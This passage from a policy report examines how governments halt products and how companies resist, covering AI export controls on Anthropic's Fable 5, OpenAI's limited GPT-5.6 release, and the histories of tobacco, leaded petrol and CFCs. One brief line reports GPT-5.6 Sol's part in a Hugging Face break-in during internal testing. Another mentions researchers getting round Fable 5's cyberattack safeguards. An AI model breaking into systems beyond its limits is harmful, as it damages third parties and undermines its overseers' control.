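A court order that protects one developer from a halt also puts pressure on the others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that an injunction against a federal policy should normally protect only those who sued. If OpenAI won an injunction and Anthropic had not sued, Anthropic would have to stop while OpenAI continued. Even a company that supported the halt would then have a strong reason to sue.

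### An act of Congress, an agency order or a state law

The defences available to a company depend heavily on who ordered the halt.

| Defence | Act of Congress | Federal agency order | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | Weak | Strong unless a statute clearly grants the power | Weak |
| Poor justification | Weak | Often strong | Weak |
| Free speech | Depends on the law's aim | Depends on the order's aim | Depends on the law's aim |
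| Federal preemption | Does not apply | Does not apply | Strong if Congress has acted |
| Interstate commerce | Does not apply | Does not apply | Strong only if the law reaches outside the state |
| Compensation | Money only, and seldom | Money only, and seldom | Money only, and seldom |

An agency order is the easiest kind of halt to challenge under ordinary law. The company can dispute the agency's authority, its evidence and its choice of remedy, and needs to win on only one. National-security orders are harder to challenge where Congress has limited judicial review, which helps explain why an administration without an AI statute turned to export controls.

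A state can ban a product without permission from Congress, and its legislators do not have to calculate the cost of each life they save. But Congress can override a state's halt at any time, and the halt cannot stop AI training outside the state.

If Congress imposes the halt, a company loses most of these defences. Its power over interstate commerce is broad enough to cover training a model for private use, since the Supreme Court held in 2005 that Congress could ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for themselves. Courts don't require Congress to compile evidence as an agency must. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok even while assuming that free-speech rules applied to it. The Constitution would still forbid Congress to punish a named company without a trial, and Congress would have to define what it was banning. A ban on "superintelligence" with no precise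 definition might be too vague to enforce, but a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be clear.

An act of Congress that sets a numerical limit on training for every developer would therefore be the hardest halt to overturn. Companies would be unlikely to defeat such a law in court, so they have a strong reason to try to stop it from passing.

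## What happens when a company is ordered to stop?

Even a halt that survives every legal challenge needs somebody to enforce it. TikTok lost in Congress and then in the Supreme Court, but Americans went without the video app for only about 14 hours.

### The TikTok law and the president who did not enforce it

In April 2024 Congress passed a law aimed at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Members feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. TikTok had urged its users to call Congress in protest. They flooded the switchboards on the day a House committee considered the bill, but the committee approved it 50–0.

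A U.S. law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. After that, as the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains, companies in the United States could no longer lawfully distribute, maintain or update the app. The law therefore restricted Apple, Google and the firms that hosted TikTok's data, but not ordinary users. The penalty was $5,000 for each user a company unlawfully served, so an app store that supplied TikTok to 100 million people risked $500 billion.

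All nine justices upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. They accepted that the government had good reason to keep China from collecting data on TikTok's 170 million American users. TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January, with a message telling users that Donald Trump, who was about to take office, had indicated he would help. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 but now had "a warm spot" for it, because he thought it had won him young voters. On 19 January he promised that companies would face no penalty for keeping TikTok running, and the app came back within hours. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to put it back in their stores.

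The law let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well under way. Trump instead told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and then kept renewing the instruction. Tokmakov (2026), in *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026*, counts five executive orders. The last, in September 2025, moved the deadline to 23 January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026).

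ByteDance closed a deal the day before. The software company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi, together own 45% of the new American business (Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026)). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the law's limit of 20%, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026).

Congress got the change of ownership it wanted, and ByteDance is unlikely to have sold without the threat of a ban. But the sale came a year late, and the delay was possible only because one official had decided to put off enforcing a valid law. Enforcing it would have angered a huge number of voters, but Trump was also grateful to TikTok, so it is hard to know how much the risk of angering them influenced the decision.

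### Uber and Juul stayed on sale while they appealed

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab companies, refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, but the law let Uber keep operating during its appeals. TfL objected to how Uber reported serious crimes and to its explanation of Greyball, software that could hide its cars from inspectors. Uber had about 3.5 million users in London, and more than 850,000 people signed a petition to save it.

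When the appeal reached a magistrate in June 2018, Uber conceded that TfL had been right to refuse. It argued that it had since reformed, and got a 15-month licence. TfL refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and made at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed again and won an 18-month licence in 2020, and TfL itself granted a 30-month licence in 2022. The refusals never interrupted Uber's service in London, but they did make the company report crimes to the police and check its drivers' identities more carefully.

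Juul, an American e-cigarette maker, kept selling for a similar reason. On 23 June 2022 the FDA refused to authorise its products and ordered them off the market because some of Juul's safety data were inadequate or contradictory, including data on chemicals that might leak from its pods. An appeals court paused the order the next day. Less than two weeks later the FDA itself suspended the order, saying the application raised scientific questions that needed further review. It withdrew the refusal in 2024 and authorised Juul's tobacco- and menthol-flavoured products in July 2025.

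Delay normally hurts a company that needs approval before it can sell a product. But the FDA had let existing e-cigarettes, including Juul's, stay on sale while it reviewed them, so three years of delay helped the company. The order still hurt Juul, and that summer the tobacco company Altria, which owned about a third of it, cut its valuation of that stake from $1.6 billion to $450 million, partly because it thought the order might stand.

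### Orders that took effect at once

Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors, had no such grace period. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed that, but it took its driverless cars off California's roads the same day and stopped them in other states two days later.

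After the suspension, Cruise never again carried passengers in California without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and blamed the cost of expanding in a crowded market. The suspension was probably not the only cause, but because of it Cruise had lost its chief executive, a quarter of its staff and a year in which its rival Waymo kept operating. Shortly before General Motors ended the funding, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

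Of the companies in these cases, only X, Elon Musk's social network, openly defied an order. Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, had told it to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and in August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, leaving the court with no local representative to hold responsible. On 30 August Moraes ordered the whole network suspended in Brazil. The telecoms regulator passed the order to more than 20,000 internet providers, and anyone who used a technical workaround to reach X faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day.

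Moraes had already frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Musk's satellite internet company, Starlink. Starlink said it would not block X until he released them, but it gave in on 3 September with the freeze still in place. X briefly became reachable again in September when it changed how it routed its traffic, and Moraes responded with a new daily fine. By early October X had blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Moraes let it return on 8 October, after 39 days. Many of X's more than 20 million Brazilian users had moved to its competitor Bluesky in the meantime.

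OpenAI gave in much faster in Italy. The country's data protection authority ordered it on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it trained ChatGPT on, and no way to keep children out. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, and it blocked Italian users within a day. It then added an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form people could use to keep their personal data out of training, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

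The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that after the block began, output in Italy roughly halved for two working days and then recovered. They also found more use of tools that disguise a user's location. A national block may therefore stop a company from offering its chatbot in a country without stopping determined people there from using it.

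### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

The US government used a letter the first time it forced an AI company to withdraw a leading model. The company was Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

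At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans, whose use the order had not restricted.

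Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the department claimed. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreigner in the world. The department also had not previously treated use of a program over the internet as an export, and had published three opinions to the contrary between 2009 and 2014.

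Lawyers disagreed about whether the order would survive a challenge. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible, since a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. He was writing before the department's letter became public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* later pointed out that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. That essay called the legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems the fairer verdict given what the department wrote.

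The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and the company had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as narrow and complained that the government had given only verbal evidence of it. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models. It later tested several older, weaker models and found that all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could easily check it.

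Despite these objections, Anthropic obeyed and negotiated. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept out of the way to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had recently filed for its stock market listing, so a long court case over its best product would have come at a bad time. Instead, a customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court therefore decided whether the order was lawful, and the department can still send another.

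The US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised officials earlier access to its models, and staff and computing power to test them.

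The government won all this with a doubtful legal argument and very little procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI complied when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant agency had tested and approved the model, while Tom's Hardware reported that he warned Altman not to release it without approval.

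OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. About 20 partners had access, according to The Stack, and OpenAI shared their names with the government, which gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", but was going along with the request because that seemed the best way to a wider release within weeks. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

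Nobody has identified a legal basis for this delay, and the administration denied needing one. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That is formally correct, since the executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides only for voluntary sharing. OpenAI also called its decision voluntary when Roytburg and Nolan compared it with Anthropic's in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

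But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models overnight. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order, so it might have accepted some delay anyway.

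The delay could not have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol's reported part in the Hugging Face break-in, because this happened during an internal test. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the White House met the leading developers to discuss a framework for reviewing models before launch. The framework would again be voluntary. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), it would reportedly cover only the models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

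### Why some of the orders held

| Product | Who acted | Time off the market | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, US | Congress, 2024 | About 14 hours | Part-sale to US-led group, 2026 |
| Uber, London | City regulator, 2017 and 2019 | None | Licensed after reforms |
| Juul, US | FDA, 2022 | None | Authorised, 2025 |
| X, Brazil | Supreme Court judge, 2024 | 39 days | X obeyed and paid |
| Cruise, California | State regulator, 2023 | Permanent | Owner closed the business |
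| ChatGPT, Italy | Data regulator, 2023 | Four weeks | Returned with privacy changes |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department, 2026 | 19 days | Returned with a new filter |
| GPT-5.6 | White House request, 2026 | Launch limited for 13 days | Full release |

These are famous cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies obey. Still, outright disobedience looks rare. Most of the companies complied as soon as an order was binding, and put their effort into keeping orders from becoming binding or into negotiating permission to resume.

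Officials did best where they controlled something the company could not quickly replace. Cruise needed permits to put cars on the road. From abroad, X could ignore a Brazilian judge, but it needed internet providers to reach Brazilian users. ChatGPT and Fable were easy to stop because they ran on computers their developers controlled, and both developers had too much to lose by refusing. The same order would achieve much less against a model that anyone can download. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was one of several that could reproduce the attack in Amazon's report, and a letter to Anthropic did nothing to restrict it.

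A choke point is not enough by itself, though. Whether a company can keep operating during an appeal can matter more to it than the appeal itself. Uber depended on a licence just as Cruise did, and the regulators in both cities had evidence of danger and of dishonest or careless management. But Cruise's suspension applied immediately, while Uber could keep operating through four and a half years of refusals, appeals and short licences.

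TikTok and X make a similar pair. App stores could block TikTok as effectively as internet providers could block X, and Congress and a unanimous Supreme Court backed the American law, whereas Brazil's suspension began with one judge. But Moraes pursued every attempt to get round his order, while Trump told his officials not to enforce the law. A government can also be willing to enforce an order without favouring regulation in general. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that the Trump administration publicly championed deregulation in the same summer that it intervened against both Anthropic and OpenAI.

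The cases only partly support the idea that having enough users protects a product from being stopped. A judge in Brazil cut off more than 20 million people, and TfL refused Uber a second time despite the petition. TikTok's users did not persuade Congress, but they may well have persuaded the president, the only one of these decision-makers whom they had helped elect and who could let the matter drop. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, but many of them were abroad and could not vote in the United States. Some European politicians could only complain about an American "kill switch".

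Customers could also switch to a competitor, which makes it easier to stop one company than a whole industry. San Franciscans could ride with Waymo, and Brazilians could post on Bluesky.

The events of summer 2026 nevertheless count against the view that AI companies are too powerful to stop. Anthropic, worth more than $900 billion, complied with a letter it thought unjustified by withdrawing its best models the same evening. OpenAI limited a launch without receiving a formal order. Neither company's lobbyists, investors or lawyers prevented this.

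But officials in both cases wanted the product back on the market soon. Rozenshtein suggested that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, since a long ban on a leading model could weaken confidence in the whole American industry. All of these products except Cruise, whose owner gave up, returned in less than six weeks. A company that cooperates with a 19-day interruption can expect to earn back most of its losses, which would not be true of a halt lasting years.

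None of the orders stopped a company from developing its next product, either. Anthropic could keep training models while Fable was unavailable, and Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver on board. App stores, internet providers and road permits control whether a product reaches customers, and a model in training has no customers yet. To stop training, officials would have to control the chips, electricity or data centres for much longer than Brazil kept X offline.

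## How other industries fought being stopped, and why some lost

Most of the companies that officials stopped in recent years had their product back within weeks. The makers of cigarettes, leaded petrol, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels faced demands to stop for good, and resisted for decades. Drivers can no longer buy leaded petrol anywhere, and companies have almost stopped making the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer. Cigarettes and fossil fuels are still on sale nearly everywhere. All four industries had early warnings that their products were dangerous, and all four paid people to cast doubt on those warnings. Because their tactics were so similar, something else must explain why two lost.

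### Tobacco

The American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and larger studies confirmed the link in 1950. Cigarette companies followed this research closely. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, told the company that the clinical data tended to support a connection between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In December, after magazines reported that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose role Brandt describes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*.

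John Hill, the founder of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, persuaded the tobacco companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In January 1954 the companies announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee in more than 400 newspapers and promised to put people's health above every other business concern. The committee paid for real research, but it also publicized the views of scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

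SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes a 1969 memo from the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson: "Doubt is our product." Its author wanted to print defensive messages in cigarette advertisements to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Three years later Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*). Doubt was enough because people who enjoyed smoking, and politicians from tobacco-growing states, only needed a reason to think the question was open.

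In private, the tobacco companies expressed less doubt. Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. At about the same time, an anonymous source leaked thousands of Brown & Williamson's papers. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of medical articles on the leaked papers, which covered the company's nicotine research, its efforts to manipulate science and its plans for avoiding lawsuits.

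The tobacco industry also used voluntary agreements to avoid binding rules. A 1989 planning document for a large British-based company showed that tobacco firms knew such agreements did not work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The firms promoted the agreements anyway, partly because negotiating them gave the firms credibility with ministers. Children in Britain still saw plenty of cigarette marketing after the industry agreed to limit it.

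Lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to give ground, which health evidence had not done. For forty years the companies defeated almost every smoker who sued them, usually by arguing that smokers had chosen the risk. The warning labels that Congress required from 1966 strengthened that defence. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that smokers could not sue over the lack of stronger warnings in advertisements after 1969, because Congress had already settled what the warnings should be. Then in 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies' usual defence was hard to use against the state, because it had not chosen the risk.

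Other states copied Mississippi, and in 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also accepted limits on marketing and closed three of the industry's research bodies, including the successor to Hill's committee. But the payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so the settlement gave states a reason to keep the companies in business. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and more than 30 states asked for a smaller bond so that the company could keep paying them.

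In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, found that the main tobacco companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for half a century. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that she barred them from reviving the research bodies they had closed. She could not make them give up past profits, because an appeals court had ruled that out the year before. Her main remedy was an order to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first until 2017.

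Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, though its biggest competitors opposed it. The company sold about half of America's cigarettes, and limits on advertising make it harder for other brands to win customers from the market leader. Rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Years earlier, Philip Morris had persuaded experts advising the FDA to hear its case, and it was satisfied with their report, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. The law lets the FDA set standards for cigarettes but forbids it to ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, so the company accepted restrictions in return for protection against having its product stopped.

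Those restrictions, along with taxes and smoking bans in public places, have helped cut the share of American adults who smoke from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% now. But no large country has banned cigarettes. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 that would have stopped shops from ever selling them to anyone born after 2008, but a new government repealed it before it took effect. Its finance minister had said that cigarette tax revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

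### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful ones. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, estimated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year. General Motors sold it in partnership with DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey under the name "Ethyl", which didn't mention lead.

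People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked DuPont whether anyone had studied the danger. Midgley answered that the question had received very serious consideration but that there were no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale about a month later.

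General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the contract at first let the bureau publish its conclusions fairly freely. By the summer of 1924, the Ethyl Corporation had won the right to approve anything the bureau wrote before it was published.

That October, 40 of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey developed severe lead poisoning. Some hallucinated or became violent, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. A day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines reported that exhaust from leaded petrol seemed to pose little danger to the public. Midgley blamed the victims for carelessness and washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters, although he had needed a long holiday the year before to recover from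 lead poisoning.

The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the companies to prove it was harmless before selling it. Most of the public health officials there thought a ban would be unfair without proof of harm. But the companies were losing the argument in the newspapers, and at the end of the conference Ethyl announced that it would suspend sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

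This was effectively a moratorium, though no law required it, and it ended because the investigation was too small to find the danger. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol for up to two years. The exposed men had slightly more lead in their bodies but no obvious poisoning, and in January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban. It warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked the government to keep studying the question. The government left that work to Ethyl. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical director, dominated the research for the next four decades and maintained that lead was natural in the body and harmless below a certain level.

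Ethyl's most effective argument in 1925 was that no other additive would work. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, shows that the companies knew this was false. Midgley had published a paper in 1922 that named alcohol and benzene as ways to stop knocking. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote privately that benzene blends were as good as Ethyl or better. The conference organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives, but dropped the topic at the last minute. If they had kept it, officials could have compared leaded petrol with the alternatives, rather than treating the decision as a choice between leaded petrol and the future of the car.

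By the early 1970s American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. While trying to work out the age of the Earth, the geochemist Clair Patterson had found lead contaminating nearly everything he measured. He published his results in 1965 and lost research funding. In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act and gave the new EPA power over fuel additives. Carmakers decided to meet the Act's limits on other pollutants with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol for its own cars.

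Catalytic converters would have phased out lead only as fast as people replaced their old cars. EPA therefore also proposed to cut the lead in petrol for health reasons, and gave the job to two recent recruits, Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall that a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better paid job, and that industry representatives told EPA's chief that lead was an essential nutrient. Oil companies said the rule might close as many as 50 refineries. One small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. The two men were describing their own success, though they believe colleagues left them alone because hardly anyone expected them to win.

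Ethyl, DuPont and other manufacturers sued to block EPA's limits on lead in petrol and won before a three-judge panel. The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act let EPA control an additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm from lead in petrol alone. Nobody could provide that, because people also absorb lead from food and old paint, and lead from all sources mixes in the blood. The majority replied that a town can be in danger from a hurricane that never arrives. EPA could therefore act on a significant risk, and could count lead from petrol as an addition to lead from other sources.

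If a law let officials halt AI models that "will endanger" the public, courts today might read it the same way. The judges in 1976 deferred heavily to EPA's interpretation, which courts no longer do, but they also relied on the ordinary meaning of "endanger". Officials would still need evidence of the risk, and EPA had a lot of it by 1976.

Lead levels in American children fell quickly once the rule took effect, and the share with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. Makers of the lead additive then depended on sales abroad. The British maker Octel ran advertisements headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer" in New Zealand and other countries, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, and New Zealand's energy minister began to waver over the phase-out. In 2010 Octel's successor, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing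 officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. Drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a statement from the UN Environment Programme.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. In the meantime it funded research, asked legislators to wait two or three years and warned that CFC-related business employed 200,000 Americans.

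Customers and officials moved faster than DuPont wanted. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other brands followed, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European governments largely did not follow, and American manufacturers lost about a fifth of the world market. When EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against them. Scientists then lowered their estimates of the damage, the Reagan administration showed little interest, and DuPont stopped funding research on replacements.

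DuPont later defended this position by arguing that the theory predicted only gradual damage, which left time to finish the research. That was a fair reading of the science until 1985, when British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. In September 1986 DuPont said it would support an international limit on CFCs. A year later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

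DuPont still resisted going further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that he had changed his position after an international panel found that ozone had already thinned over the United States and Europe. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production. The protocol has since halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

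Historians explain DuPont's change of mind in several ways. The company credited the science, and its quick reaction in March 1988 supports that. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the important decision came in 1986, when the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, and that DuPont expected to make money from it.

CFCs had become an ordinary bulk chemical with low profits. Replacements would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected them to cost five to ten times as much. An example with made-up figures shows why DuPont needed a ban to profit from replacements. A company sells 100 million kilograms of CFCs a year at a profit of 5 cents a kilogram, and earns $5 million. It could make $1 a kilogram on a replacement that costs six times as much, but nobody will buy the replacement while CFCs are available. If governments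 ban CFCs and customers buy only 40 million kilograms of the replacement, the company earns $40 million. Its customers hardly notice the higher price, because a refrigerator that costs hundreds of dollars contains only a dollar or two of the chemical.

This explanation also depends on a political threat. DuPont had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s but did nothing to create a market for them until it thought strict American rules were coming anyway. It then preferred a treaty that would also bind its European competitors to American rules alone. Greenpeace's hostile history *Du Pont* records that the company told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". That statement is consistent with DuPont trying to avoid another loss like the one it suffered over aerosols.

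The small number of producers made agreement easier. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) describes how DuPont alone broke the industry's united front, and how 13 producers later pooled their safety tests on replacements for CFCs. Falkner also thinks the companies' technical knowledge gave them power over the treaty, because governments had no research programmes of their own and relied on the companies to tell them how quickly CFCs could be phased out.

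Fear of lawsuits is the weakest of the explanations for DuPont's reversal. A patient with skin cancer would have had great difficulty proving that CFCs caused their tumour, let alone DuPont's CFCs. No wave of such cases had begun when the company changed its position.

DuPont got less than it expected because Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set an end date for some of the replacements, and electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water. But CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year, around 2% of DuPont's sales, so the company could absorb the loss if its expectations were wrong.

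### Fossil fuels

Smith (1998) compared DuPont's early opposition to CFC limits with several oil companies' behavior on global warming in the 1990s. The comparison was apt, but DuPont came to support limits in 1986, and the oil companies never made a similar change.

Exxon's scientists began briefing its managers on global warming in 1977, and the company later built its own climate models. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the temperature projections that Exxon's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal papers and in journals, with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on whether the comparison allowed for the difference between expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases. On average they predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade, and they were about as accurate as the forecasts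 of independent scientists.

Exxon denies that it misled anyone, and its scientists did publish much of this work openly. But the company told the general public something different. In 2017 Supran and Oreskes compared its documents with the opinion pieces it paid to print in the *New York Times*. Among those that took a position on whether people were causing climate change, about 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that they were, while 81% of the newspaper pieces expressed doubt. Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an audience in Beijing in 1997 that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier.

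Many companies besides Exxon fought limits on emissions. The Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal, car and electricity companies, campaigned against binding cuts from 1989 to 2002, although its own advisers wrote in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied. Before the Kyoto climate conference of 1997, business groups spent about $13 million on advertisements with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". Their objection was that the treaty would not limit emissions from China or India. That July the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto agreement. Treasury Secretary Bessent makes much the same argument against pausing AI.

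BP broke with the rest of its industry in 1997, as DuPont had done, and left the coalition. Its departure didn't lead to a comparable change, because BP had no replacement for oil that it could sell at a higher profit. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a national cap on emissions by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. American states and cities have since sued oil companies over the cost of climate damage, hoping to repeat Mississippi's success against tobacco companies, but none had won damages at trial by 2025.

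Coal has done much worse than oil. It produced about half of America's electricity in 2005 and less than a fifth by 2023, mainly because new drilling methods made natural gas cheap, and wind and solar power later became cheap too. Between 2007 and 2010, the gas company Chesapeake Energy and people connected with it gave the Sierra Club, an environmental group, more than $25 million for a campaign against coal power stations. This was an alliance of Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists against a product that really was harmful.

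### What the outcomes depended on

| | Tobacco | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
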